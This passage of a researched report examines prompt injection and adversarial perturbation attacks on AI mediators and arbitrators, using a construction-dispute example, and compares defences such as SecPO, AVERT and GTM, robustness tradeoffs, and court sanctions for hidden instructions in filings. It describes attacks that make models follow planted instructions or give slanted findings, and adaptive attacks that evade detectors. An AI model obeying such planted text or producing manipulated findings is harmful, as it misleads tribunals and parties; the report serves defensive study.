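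The first warning suits mediation fairly well, because a model that treats the diary as data can still report that the site manager said to pour. It doesn't protect against a false label such as "cosmetic only", because the label is already data. Chen, Tsai and colleagues measured only attack success, so it's unclear whether such a warning makes a model give too little weight to honest writing.

Warnings helped even less against audio attacks. Chen, Wang and colleagues wrote a prompt that warned the open model Voxtral-Mini about injections and showed it examples of clean and injected inputs. For most goals, AudioHijack's success rate fell by less than seven percentage points, even though the attackers had not prepared for the warning. This is probably because the altered recording contains no instruction that the model could recognise and refuse.

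### Asking the model to check its own answer

Chen, Wang and colleagues also had the model compare its answer with the user's original request and report any inconsistency. This caught 28% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 4% of answers about clean recordings. If 10 recordings in every 1,000 were tampered with, a check with those rates would catch about three of them and raise about 40 false alarms.

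The check worked best on openly malicious answers. It almost never caught the model refusing the request or falsely saying it couldn't hear the recording, because both still looked like responses to what the user asked. A finding that the voicemail was an order would look even more like a proper response.

ECSO, a similar check for images, prompts the model to judge whether its own answer is harmful and replaces the answer if it is. When Nguyen and colleagues tested it on four open models, the average success rate of perturbation attacks was 73% to 90%, compared with 86% to 90% without a defence. ECSO helped much more when the attack made the model give harmful instructions, cutting the success rate to between 10% and 54% on three of the four models. A finding that the crack is cosmetic would not look harmful, so ECSO would be unlikely to replace it.

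### Training the model to ignore instructions

A developer can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this in *SecPO* using only typed text. Each of about 19,000 training examples paired a user's request with data in which the researchers had planted an unrelated instruction. The good answer was the one the original model gave when the instruction was absent, and the bad answer followed the instruction. Training made the good answer more likely relative to the bad one.

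An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, also trained on such pairs, but it kept the new model close to the original model's behaviour on the injected data, which was the behaviour that needed to change. SecPO uses a different reference:

**P_ideal(answer | data with injection) = P_original(answer | data without injection)**

An ideal model would answer as if the planted instruction weren't there. During training, the developer can get these answers by giving the original model the data without the instruction. Chen, Peng and colleagues also trained on stronger attacks. For each example, a program tried up to 240 wordings of the instruction against a small model, and the researchers reused the most effective ones to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B.

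A different automated attack, allowed up to 800 attempts at each case, succeeded in all cases against the original Qwen model, 93.7% after Meta-SecAlign training and 13.3% after SecPO training. The average score on six tests of ordinary ability was 88.9% before SecPO training and 89.1% after it.

The training also carried over to images. Repeat-After-Me attacks never succeeded against the SecPO model but succeeded 77% to 100% of the time against the comparison models. The SecPO model scored 95.2% on questions about documents, compared with 96.0% without the training. For printed instructions, this is the best published combination of protection and preserved reading ability, and the training removes nothing from the page.

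Other training can have the opposite effect. *Render Before Reading* found that models obey instructions more readily as text than as images, and that fine-tuning them on harmless instructions presented as images narrowed this gap. Teaching a model to follow a user's handwritten instructions may therefore make a planted note in the diary more dangerous.

Commercial developers train their models to resist injection too, and publish some results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that attacks on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A party who can test exhibits privately on the same model can also make repeated attempts.

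Later figures are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that, according to the Claude Opus 5 card, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. In a general test by the security company Gray Swan, 2.0% of attacks succeeded within 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

None of these figures is for instructions in images alone, and a model that resists instructions can still misread the evidence. Jia and colleagues misled models including Opus 5 with perturbations that contained no instruction.

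### Testing what an answer depends on

AVERT, which Nguyen and colleagues published in November 2026, looks for the effect of a perturbation inside the model. While the model answers the question as usual, AVERT examines its attention heads, the components that let each token draw information from other tokens. Each head passes this information on as vectors called values, and AVERT compares the statistics of these vectors with averages from 273 clean images.

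It looks for directions, or patterns of change across the numbers in a vector, in which the exhibit is unusual. For a direction *u*, the measure is:

**λ(u) = exhibit's average squared strength along u / clean images' average squared strength along u**

A ratio near 1 is normal, and a high one suggests that something in the exhibit is affecting the model in a way that clean images rarely do. AVERT collects the most unusual directions for each head, plus one based on how far the exhibit's average lies from the clean average. It uses 16 to 64 of a possible 128 directions, depending on the model.

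An unusual direction may also carry honest visual information, so AVERT doesn't discard it immediately. It runs two tests on the answer:

- **Dependence on the unusual directions.** AVERT removes them and recalculates how likely the model is to give the same answer. It averages the drop in log-probability over the three tokens that lose most. On Qwen2-VL it flags an average drop of 3.59 or more, which means that those tokens have typically become at least 36 times less likely.
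- **Independence from the question.** AVERT replaces the user's question with unrelated ones, such as "What is 17 plus 25?", and recalculates the probability of the answer's first four tokens. An honest answer should become much less likely. If those tokens typically become less than about seven times less likely on Qwen2-VL, AVERT flags the answer.

If either test flags the answer, the model removes the unusual directions from its reading of the image and writes a new answer. Otherwise, the user gets the original answer.

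The table compares AVERT with gradient token masking (GTM), another defence that works inside the model. Attack success is the average over four kinds of perturbation attack, and utility is the share of its ordinary ability that the model kept across 13 tests.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, GTM | Attack success, AVERT | Utility, GTM | Utility, AVERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
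| Qwen2-VL | 86.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 90.4% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 88.1% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| LLaVA | 90.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 80.3% | 96.2% |
| InternVL2.5 | 87.8% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 95.4% | 98.5% |

AVERT also preserves more of the models' ordinary ability than DiffPure does, because AVERT repairs only the answers it flags, while DiffPure redraws every image. Another defence in the comparison, CARE, removes a fixed set of directions from every image. It stopped every attack but left the models with 5% to 56% of their ordinary ability.

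Nguyen and colleagues set AVERT's thresholds to flag about 5% of clean answers. When they lowered that rate to 0.25% on Qwen2-VL, AVERT stopped only 78.6% of the attacks in that test. AVERT flags long answers more often than short ones, so most of the lost utility is on open-ended questions. Qwen2-VL's score on one open-ended test fell from 62.4 to 59.5, while its score on general questions stayed at 85.1. A mediator's reasoned finding is long and open-ended, so it could lose more utility than the average answer.

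The new answer can also be wrong. On attacked images, AVERT restored a proper answer to the user's question 60% to 70% of the time. In one test, the user asked about the breed of a dog in a photograph of a baseball player. The undefended model had correctly said there was no dog in the clean photograph, but after AVERT's repair it answered that the dog was a dachshund. A mediator asked to measure a crack might similarly give a width when there is no crack.

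### Attackers who know about AVERT

The attackers in the main experiments didn't know about AVERT. Nguyen and colleagues then gave attackers full knowledge of the defence on Qwen2-VL. Some of these attackers prepared only for AVERT's repair, and others also tried to pass its two tests.

| What the attackers prepared for | Questions each image had to work on | Success without AVERT | Success with AVERT |
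|---|---|---|---|
| Repair only | Many | 84.4% | 25.8% |
| Repair only | One | 75.0% | 22.9% |
| Repair and both tests | Many | 0% | 0% |
| Repair and both tests | One | 16.7% | 14.6% |

Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, since an attack strong enough to work usually fails one of the tests.

That is less reassuring in a dispute, where a party with a copy of the whole system could make dozens of images and file one that worked. The last row comes from 48 images, of which about eight worked on the undefended model and seven still worked with AVERT. But each of those images was built for one known question, and the same approach failed completely when an image had to work on many questions. Keeping the mediator's questions private would help.

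### Masking image tokens

GTM makes its change before the model answers. Zhang, Ma and colleagues developed it in *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) after blanking out short stretches of image tokens in attacked pictures. Blanking most stretches made no difference, but blanking a few narrow ones stopped the attack, so the attack depended on a small share of the tokens.

To find that part, GTM calculates how strongly a small change in each image token would affect the model's internal state just before the first word of the answer. It then sets the most influential 5% of tokens to zero. This adds about 0.2 seconds to an answer that took 3.3 seconds.

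GTM masks tokens in every image, including those with no hidden instructions. On a test of tiny objects in photographs 4,032 pixels square, it lowered Qwen2-VL's accuracy from 67.6% to 61.8%. That is the closest published test to finding a thin crack in a large photograph. The score on a general test fell by a similar amount, from 62.3 to 56.8, which suggests that GTM doesn't affect small details more than other content. In a photograph that shows little except bare concrete, though, the crack may well be among the most influential tokens and so be masked.

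Attackers who prepared for GTM succeeded in 5% to 32% of cases, depending on their approach and on how much they could change the image. These were jailbreak tests, so attacks meant to cause a false finding could succeed at different rates.

### Detecting altered recordings from attention

AudioHijack shifts a model's attention from the user's request toward the recording, and Chen, Wang and colleagues used that shift to detect the attack. For every attention head, their detector subtracts the answer tokens' attention to the request from their attention to the recording. A simple classifier then uses these differences to separate tampered recordings from clean ones.

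The detector had a precision of 0.98, meaning that 98% of the recordings it flagged were tampered with, and a recall of 0.93, meaning that it found 93% of the tampered ones. Against attackers who knew about the detector, precision fell to 0.90 and recall to 0.69, so it missed nearly a third of the tampered recordings. The attack's success rate fell by no more than ten percentage points.

Precision also depends on how common tampering is. Suppose half the test recordings were tampered with, but only 10 in 1,000 are in practice. The detector would then catch about nine of the ten and raise about 19 false alarms, so most of its warnings would be wrong. That is still far better than the model's check of its own answers, and a human neutral might only need to play a thirty-second voicemail to rule out a false alarm. The detector doesn't repair anything, so after a warning someone still has to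 decide what the site manager meant.

### Slanted but relevant answers

A disputant would most likely want an answer that addresses the mediator's question, sounds reasonable and favours one side. None of these methods for looking inside the model has been tested on such answers in published work. The attacks Nguyen and colleagues used, including their version of the self-interpreting images, all forced the model to produce particular text.

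AVERT's question test would probably miss a slanted finding. A perturbed photograph might make the mediator write that a crack is a normal result of curing. If AVERT replaced the question with an arithmetic problem, that sentence would become very unlikely, just as an unbiased finding would.

The other test might work if the word "normal" depends heavily on the perturbation, but in a close case a small change in probability is enough to change the answer. Suppose the model would have written "cosmetic" with a probability of 40% and "structural" with 60%, and the perturbation reverses the two. Removing the perturbation's influence lowers the probability of "cosmetic" from 60% to 40%, a factor of 1.5, which is far less than a factor of 36.

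The test could also flag a finding based on genuine evidence. AVERT's 273 clean images are mostly documents, charts, diagrams and everyday photographs, and a close-up of cracked concrete may look unusual beside them. If the finding depended on directions that represented the crack, AVERT would remove those directions and have the model answer again without that evidence.

GTM has a related weakness. When the attacker's answer began with the same token as the model's normal answer, 24.6% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 0.9% when the first tokens differed. In a mediation, a slanted finding could easily begin with the same words as an honest one, such as "The crack".

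Attention may be no better for detecting a slanted reading of the voicemail. To decide whether the site manager was asking a question, the mediator will probably attend closely to the recording even when it answers honestly.

The most relevant evidence comes from tests of the SecPO model on typed text. Chen, Peng and colleagues picked out 481 cases in which the planted instruction was close to the user's task. In one, the user wanted a diagnosis and the instruction asked for a wrong but medically plausible one. The SecPO model correctly diagnosed internal haemorrhoids, while the Meta-SecAlign model followed the instruction and diagnosed proctitis. Across the 481 cases, attacks succeeded 58.8% of the time on the original model and 12.3% on the SecPO model.

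This is encouraging, although about one attack in eight still worked. Each case contained an explicit instruction. Training of this kind may not help against a false caption or a perturbation that changes the apparent width of the crack, because neither contains an instruction for the model to ignore.

### Access to the model

An operator who rents a commercial model can add warnings and ask it to check its answers. The stronger methods need access to the model's internals. AVERT reads and edits the model's internal values, GTM calculates how the model's internal state responds to each image token, and the audio detector reads the model's attention weights. Commercial services don't normally give customers this access, so the developer would have to run these methods.

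A tribunal with an open-weight model can use all of them and can also train the model, but the parties may have the same weights. Chen, Peng and colleagues released the weights of their SecPO model, but their main tests assumed that attackers didn't have them. If a tribunal used that model as released, the builder could study it before filing the diary.

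## Why removing instructions and keeping detail conflict

Every defence tested so far loses some detail or misses some attacks. Better engineering has eased this trade-off and may ease it further, but two arguments suggest that part of it is unavoidable. The first is about perturbations and rests on a short proof. The second is about words and starts from the fact that an order or a threat can be what the parties are disputing.

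### The midpoint image

Suppose an operator wants a guarantee that no perturbation up to a certain size can change the mediator's answer. Treat everything between the submitted file and the answer, including any sanitizing, as one system. The argument has three premises:

- The system gives the same answer about a genuine exhibit and about every version of it in which no pixel value has changed by more than ε.
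- Two genuine exhibits, A and B, differ by no more than 2ε at any pixel.
- The correct answers about A and B are different.

If all three hold, the system must be wrong about A or B. To see why, take the midpoint image M, in which every pixel value lies halfway between its values in A and B:

**|Aᵢ − Mᵢ| = |Bᵢ − Mᵢ| = |Aᵢ − Bᵢ| / 2 ≤ ε**

M is within the bounds of both A and B, so the system must give M the same answer as each of them. A and B therefore get the same answer, which can't be correct for both.

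The proof holds whether the system compresses the file, redraws it or uses a better-trained model. It also holds if the system uses randomness. Even if the system only had to give the correct answer more than half the time, M would still need two different answers, each with a probability above one half, which is impossible.

Suppose the bound is 8 grey levels, and the owner's photograph shows a crack 12 levels darker than the even concrete around it. A photograph of the same floor without the crack would differ by 12 levels along the crack and nowhere else. That is less than 16, twice the bound, so a system with this guarantee must give the same answer for both floors. The first row of the table shows the brightness of the concrete and then of the crack in this case.

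| Lighting | Cracked slab | Midpoint | Sound slab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 128, 116 | 128, 122 | 128, 128 |
| Sound slab slightly darker | 128, 96 | 120, 104 | 112, 112 |

The second row uses a photograph of the undamaged slab taken in duller light. The two photographs differ by 16 levels everywhere, and the midpoint is 8 levels from each. The proof therefore covers a crack 32 levels darker than its surroundings, which most people would see at once. In general, it covers cracks that are darker than their surroundings by up to twice the bound if the lighting is identical, and up to four times the bound if it can vary.

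The system could avoid a false statement by answering "can't tell" about both floors. That would keep the guarantee, but the owner would lose the evidence.

### Too sensitive or too invariant

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) describes this conflict in terms of two kinds of error. A model is too sensitive if its answer changes when the picture's meaning doesn't, and too invariant if its answer stays the same when the meaning changes. A guarantee that the answer will stay the same prevents the first error for changes within its bound, but causes the second whenever one of those changes alters the meaning.

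The researchers tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The developers of one model had proved that it would classify at least 87% of the test digits correctly even if each pixel's brightness changed by up to 40% of the full range. One of the researchers edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, trying to turn each into a different digit. For 88% of them, at least 70% of the people who judged the image agreed on a new digit. The model agreed with the human judges on only 12%. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the model would keep its original answer even when the edited image showed a different digit.

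A change of 0.4 is about 102 levels out of 255, far more than would go unnoticed. But the change needed depends on the question. A change that is small overall can cover up a small object such as a crack, so Tramèr and colleagues expect the same conflict in any collection of pictures that includes small objects.

The conflict would disappear if the bound used a measure of distance that counted the loss of a crack as a large change and camera noise as a small one. But Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a measure that always matches human judgement is as hard as answering the original question perfectly.

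### The cost in accuracy

The midpoint proof needs two genuine exhibits that are close together. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found a related tradeoff in how a model combines evidence. In their mathematical example, a model sorts inputs into two classes. One strong clue, with a value of 1 or −1, is right 95% of the time. Many weak clues are almost useless individually, but their average is right more than 99% of the time.

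With 10,000 weak clues, each needs to lean towards the correct class by only 0.03, even if its random variation has a standard deviation of 1. An attacker who can shift every clue by 0.06 reverses the lean of all the weak clues and barely affects the strong one. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any model facing such an attacker obeys this limit:

**accuracy under attack ≤ δ × p / (1 − p)**

Here δ is the model's error rate without an attack and *p* is the reliability of the strong clue. When *p* is 0.95, the limit on accuracy under attack is 19δ. A model that is right 99% of the time without an attack can be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is right 96% of the time can reach at most 76%. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time with or without an attack. More training data wouldn't change these limits.

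A hairline crack in a photo can be as faint as the camera noise. No single pixel then reveals it, but a model may find it by combining a thousand pixels along its length. Shifting each of those pixels slightly could hide it. A model that ignores such faint evidence is harder to fool, but it also misses the crack.

### Pictures that are far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) dispute that genuine pictures with different correct answers lie so close together. They measured the distance from each picture in four standard collections to the nearest one in a different class, where distance is the largest difference at any pixel. In CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, the smallest distance was about 54 levels. With a bound of 8, two pictures conflict only if they are at most 16 levels apart.

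They also prove a converse to the midpoint argument. If any two pictures with different correct answers are more than twice the bound apart, a perfectly accurate classifier with the guarantee exists. It can choose the class of the nearest genuine picture. They conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic".

Strong detail can therefore survive. With a bound of 8, the proof doesn't prevent a system from recognising a crack 60 levels darker than the concrete, or from distinguishing "now" from "not" in black ink on white paper. DiffPure loses much of the text in documents because of a weakness in the method, not because the proof requires it. The faint crack remains a problem, because a sound floor and a finely cracked one can look much more alike than a cat and a lorry. Yang and colleagues warn that curated test collections may give a false sense of security.

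Even when a suitable classifier exists, training may not find it. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) makes this point with its "No Free Robustness" theorem. Current training to resist perturbations also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared resistant models with ordinary models of identical architecture. With a perturbation bound of 8, the resistant models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 14.0 points less accurate on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. Yang and colleagues' measurements suggest that at least the CIFAR-10 loss isn't inevitable.

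Results from multimodal models support that view. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) tests the open model LLaVA with several vision encoders trained to resist perturbations. The table shows how often the model correctly answered questions about text in photographs, with attacks limited to a bound of 8.

| Vision encoder | Unaltered photographs | Strongest attack |
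|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.9% | 0% |
| FARE | 31.0% | 5.7% |
| Sim-CLIP | 24.9% | 4.7% |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 39.0% | 16.4% |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 42.3% | 17.8% |

FARE and Sim-CLIP are retrained versions of an existing encoder, while the AdvXLCLIP encoders were trained on attacked images from the start, using a huge collection of captioned pictures. This training almost eliminated the loss of accuracy on honest text, although AdvXLCLIP-H is also larger than the other encoders. Under attack, AdvXLCLIP-H's accuracy still fell by more than half.

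Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, offer an explanation for the slow progress. They estimated how many independent ways an image can vary while a network remains confident that it shows, for example, a cat. For an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, the estimate was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 10 to 20 for real photographs of one kind of object. Almost any picture is therefore close to an image the network would classify as a cat. Even the most resistant of the 18 networks they compared assigned a far wider range of images to a category than people do.

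*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found that image classifiers that resist perturbations can still draw the boundaries between categories very differently from people. A tribunal that wants a model to judge cracks would therefore have to compare its judgements with those of engineers.

### Asking for a weaker guarantee

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022) argue in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* that the answer should be correct for each altered picture and need not stay the same throughout the bound. In the slab's midpoint image, the crack is 6 levels darker than the concrete, so the correct answer is that the picture shows a very faint crack. A system can give that answer and still recognise both the original crack and the sound floor.

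There is some evidence that the correct answer can change within a commonly used bound. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) examined 2,629 altered CIFAR-10 pictures that had fooled a leading model, and classified 727 as invalid based on judgements from people and GPT-4. It makes little sense to require a model to give the original answer for such pictures.

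But a mediator has to decide what happened to the floor, not just what the photograph shows. The builder could have made the midpoint image by lightening a photograph of a cracked floor, or the owner could have made it by darkening a photograph of a sound one. A system that accurately reports a faint crack has resisted any attempt to manipulate it and may still be wrong about the floor. Pang and colleagues' definition therefore turns the problem into ordinary forgery detection, which requires evidence about where the file came from.

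Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, instead reject using one bound for every exhibit. They note that a system can't give different answers to two exhibits whose protected regions overlap, so they extend each exhibit's protection only until an exhibit with the opposite answer is equally close. With identical lighting, the photograph of the faint crack would be protected against changes of just under 6 levels, and a photograph of a crack 60 levels darker than the concrete would be protected against changes of just under 30. *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) reports that a bound of 8 was too large for some CIFAR-10 pictures and needlessly small for others, and applies a similar idea to training.

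This avoids giving up accuracy for an unrealistic guarantee, but it protects the closest cases least. The parties are most likely to dispute those cases, and a party could still overturn the answer by changing the faint crack by 6 levels.

An operator might also decide that it doesn't need to protect against every possible change. Very few changes within 8 levels would make a particular model give a particular answer, and a defence can concentrate on those. AVERT does this by repairing only suspicious answers.

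Malik and colleagues tried an even simpler method, adding random noise to the image before an ordinary model read it. Accuracy under attack rose from near zero to about the level of specially trained models, with little loss on unaltered images. This worked even when the attackers allowed for the noise, but Malik and colleagues say the result doesn't extend to attackers with full knowledge of the system.

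Selective defences can therefore do much better than the proof might suggest, but they aren't guaranteed to stop every attack. They also have little to detect when a party fades the crack in a picture, because the edited picture contains no instruction.

### Using more than one version or source

An operator can keep the original and give the model a cleaned copy. The system could also choose the version that suits the question, using a cleaned photograph to count the columns and the original to examine the crack. Neither approach relies on one version for every purpose, and both preserve detail that cleaning would destroy.

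The proof still applies to each answer, because it covers any rule that turns one submitted file into one answer, even a rule that consults several versions of the file. If the original determines the answer about the faint crack, that answer has no guarantee. The operator must also know in advance which questions depend on fine detail.

A second photograph taken closer to the crack can help more, because it can record detail missing from the first. Suppose the crack would look 60 levels darker than the concrete if it filled a whole pixel. From the owner's position it fills only a fifth of a pixel, so it appears 12 levels darker. From a fifth of that distance, it would fill the pixel and appear 60 levels darker, which exceeds the 32-level limit even in varying light. An engineer could also measure the crack's width with a gauge, without relying on a photograph.

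The new evidence should come from someone other than the submitting party, who could alter a second photograph as easily as the first. It also has to be obtainable, and nobody can record the site manager's voicemail a second time or photograph the crack again if the owner has since repaired the floor.

The proof also applies to audio recordings, with measurements of the sound wave in place of pixels, but it may be less of a problem for the voicemail. A change in pitch alters much of the wave, so recordings of an order and a question will usually differ far more than images of a faintly cracked floor and an undamaged one.

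### Commands as evidence

A perturbation is not part of what the photograph recorded, so no evidence would be lost if software could remove it cleanly. Planted words are harder to separate from evidence. A filter that protects the model by deleting instructions usually has to recognise them from the text, without knowing who wrote a line or why. In many disputes, a command, threat or promise is the fact the mediator has to establish, so the filter must either delete evidence or let through planted instructions that look the same.

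If a filter deletes "Pour today, don't wait." from the site diary, the page still records the weather, the crew, the concrete delivery and the pour. The filter adds nothing false, but the page now reads as though the foreman chose the day himself, which helps the owner.

Suppose the builder also submits a letter that the owner sent a week before the pour: "If the floor isn't finished by Friday, you won't be paid for last month. Don't mention this to the engineer." A filter that removes imperatives would delete the second sentence, even though that sentence suggests the owner had something to hide. It would keep the threat, which is grammatically a statement. A broader filter for pressure or manipulation might delete the threat as well, and then nothing would explain why the builder agreed to pour on a bad morning.

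Tests on AI agents show the same problem. *PISanitizer* (2025) describes a filter that removes instructions from a document before the model reads it but can't distinguish harmless instructions from harmful ones. On AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks, the filter reduced the success rate of attacks from 48% to 3%. It raised the agent's score on its proper tasks from 0.40 to 0.67 under attack, but lowered it from 0.82 to 0.71 when there was no attack. Of the 13 cases the researchers examined in which the filter had done harm, 11 contained genuine instructions that the agent needed.

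*Self-Study Reconsidered* (2026) tested three filters against 17 kinds of injection and found that filtering can reduce obedience to planted instructions while preserving most legitimate text. But it measured preservation as the share of legitimate characters that remained. If a filter deleted only the site manager's 23-character order from a 1,500-character diary page, it would score 98.5% for preservation and still lose the builder's main evidence.

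### Telling commands apart

A more careful filter can use context. *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) describes SONAR, which finds injected text by how sentences relate to each other and tries to keep what the user's task requires. This approach challenges the premise that genuine and planted commands look alike. For example, a filter that deleted only text addressed to the mediator would keep both the order to pour and the owner's letter.

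Context can also cause a filter to make mistakes. When SONAR finds a suspicious sentence, it also deletes neighbouring sentences that look suspicious. If the builder wrote a planted note beside the order, the filter might remove both.

Some lines would also be ambiguous to a person. Suppose the diary contains the words "Put down that we all agreed to pour." If the site manager said this to the foreman, it may show that he wanted a false record. If the builder added it before the mediation, the builder may have been trying to make the AI mediator report an agreement. A filter that sees only the text must treat the two cases alike. This is the midpoint problem again, except that here the two exhibits are identical.

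The other main reply is that the operator doesn't need to delete commands. It can label the whole page as evidence, use a model trained, as in SecPO, to ignore planted instructions, or rewrite each command as a report. With the last option, the order becomes "According to the diary, the site manager told the foreman to pour that day." This keeps the relevant fact and makes the model less likely to follow the sentence as an instruction.

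Rewriting instructions as reports works well for clear orders, but it can settle the point in dispute. "You could pour today" might be permission, advice or a polite order, and whoever writes that the manager "told" or "allowed" the foreman to pour has chosen one of these meanings. The operator can quote the exact words beside the report, but the model then reads the possible instruction again and might follow it.

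Even a model that never follows instructions in an exhibit must let the exhibit influence its finding. A genuine order to pour should make the mediator more likely to hold the owner responsible, and a forged order would have the same effect if the model treated it as genuine. The mediator needs the author and date of the line "Put down that we all agreed to pour".

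## Disclosure, human inspection and sanctions

A tribunal can't tell from the scan alone who wrote a line in the diary or when. It can ask the builder for the original book, question the foreman and the site manager, and penalize anyone who tampered with the page. Procedures like these can also help with attacks that sanitizing doesn't reliably stop. Courts have already used some of these procedures against people who hid instructions for AI in written filings.

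### Hidden text in court filings

In *Elliott v. New York Bariatric Group*, a man representing himself in the Connecticut Superior Court filed a motion for default on 24 July 2026. According to the ruling, quoted in Techdirt's *Pro Se Plaintiff Caught Hiding Prompt Injections In Court Filings* (2026), the motion contained tiny white text telling any AI model to agree with the filing and help reverse a clerk's earlier decision. Judge Walter Spader noticed unusual white space while reading on paper, according to Bush and Gray's *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks* (2026).

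The court warned the plaintiff about hidden text and called a hearing. He hid more text in a later filing, and on the morning of the hearing he added a hidden greeting and a link to a video. He said the original instruction was an audit of the court's AI systems and the later messages were a joke. The judge didn't believe him, according to *Court Sanction for Plaintiff’s Use of Prompt-Injection* (Berman, 2026), which quotes the ruling at length.

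Koebler (2026), in *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, reports that the court doesn't use AI to process documents. In the ruling, the judge makes the narrower claim that AI doesn't review filings, so the hidden text affected no decision. He did use Google's Gemini to translate a Brazilian ruling. He considered the attempt itself wrong and compared it to an ex parte communication, a private message to the decision-maker that the other side can't answer.

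On 6 August the judge withdrew the plaintiff's permission to file electronically and required him to file on paper. The judge called this the narrowest measure that would reliably work. Printing removes white text, which leaves no ink on the page. Printing would not remove legible words from a photograph, and a poor print of the slab might not show the crack. Bush and Gray describe the decision as apparently the first in the United States to sanction prompt injection aimed at a court.

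A Brazilian labour court in Parauapebas had acted earlier, on 12 May 2026, jointly fining two lawyers 10% of the amount claimed, or about R$84,250. Sagin, in *Quando a petição vira armadilha*, quotes the white text in their client's initial claim, which told AI to contest the claim superficially and not to challenge the documents. Since defendants contest claims, the wording seems aimed mainly at the opposing lawyer's AI. The defendant never responded, but the court held that the attempt was enough for a fine.

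In November, Tom's Hardware's *Brazilian lawyers busted for attempting to manipulate court's AI with prompt injection* described a $16,000 fine on two lawyers. This is the same case, since the hidden wording and the court region match. Sagin credits the discovery to the judge, who noticed odd formatting in the document, but the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, credits the court's AI tool, Galileu. According to CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026), Galileu flagged the text and blocked it from being processed, and the judge also checked it.

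Labour courts have imposed at least one other sanction. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026), an AI-generated summary, describes a lawyer in Bahia whose hidden prompt Galileu also detected. Brazil's Supreme Court found its first case in September, after its technology office alerted a justice. Macia's *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (2026) reports that the hidden passages contained more than 400 words of argument for the lawyer's side and suggested the outcome. A filter that looked only for commands might have missed most of this text.

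None of these cases involved a photograph or a recording. CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) lists images read by OCR as a possible route for an attack, but the incidents it cites involved hidden text in petitions. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried anything else, because the courts found the text through odd formatting or with software that reads text, and neither method would reveal a perturbation of an image or recording.

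### How the AAA AI Arbitrator handles exhibits

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) offers its AI Arbitrator for two-party commercial and construction cases without live witnesses, if both parties agree to use it. The slab dispute could be such a case. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page describes the process:

1. The parties submit position statements, evidence and legal authorities.
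2. The AI summarises the claims, exhibits and law. The parties confirm these summaries or edit them.
3. The AI writes summaries of the case, the parties' positions and the key issues, along with a timeline. The parties can comment on these for the human arbitrator.
4. The AI analyses the key issues and drafts an award. The arbitrator reviews this work, but the parties see neither the analysis nor the draft.
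5. The arbitrator revises the draft, decides the case and issues the award.

The page doesn't mention prompt injection or list the file types the system accepts. Neither do the American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026, which refer to AI descriptions of exhibits. The AAA calls the cases "documents-only", but that phrase may not exclude photographs. It's therefore unclear whether the AI would examine the slab photograph itself, or whether the builder could submit the voicemail.

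The American Arbitration Association also says that the system analyses only the materials submitted in each case. This restriction keeps out unreliable websites but not instructions in exhibits, which are part of those materials.

The main safeguard is the human arbitrator, whom the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* makes responsible for finding and correcting the AI's errors. The release notes warn that one screen may wrongly report that the claimant submitted no position statement, which an arbitrator who has the statement will easily notice. A slanted reading of a faint crack is much harder to recognise, because an honest reader might have reached the same view.

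### When the submitting party checks the summary

If the AI misread the foreman's "told now to pour" as "told not to pour", the builder would correct it immediately, because parties know their own exhibits and want to fix errors that hurt them. But the builder gains nothing by correcting an error that helps him, and if he caused the error, he will confirm the summary. His confirmation could then mislead the arbitrator into thinking that someone has checked the summary.

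Letting parties edit the AI's summaries creates another risk. If later steps rely on the edited summaries, a party could add a favourable description, or even a typed instruction, without altering the exhibit. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping the AI's original wording, marking every edit and showing the edits to the other party.

The other party has a motive to look for errors that favour the submitting party. In the AAA process, the builder could object to a case summary that described the owner's hairline crack as five millimetres wide, but not to a slant that appeared only in the private analysis.

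Whether a perturbation could cause such a slant depends on what the AI reads at that stage. If it works only from the earlier description, the perturbation must corrupt that description, and the parties have a chance to notice. If it examines the photograph again, the first description may be accurate and the later analysis slanted. The AAA may have good reasons to keep a draft award private, but it could still show both parties the factual statements about each exhibit that the draft relies on, such as "the crack is a normal result of curing", without the legal reasoning.

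### What people can detect in a photograph

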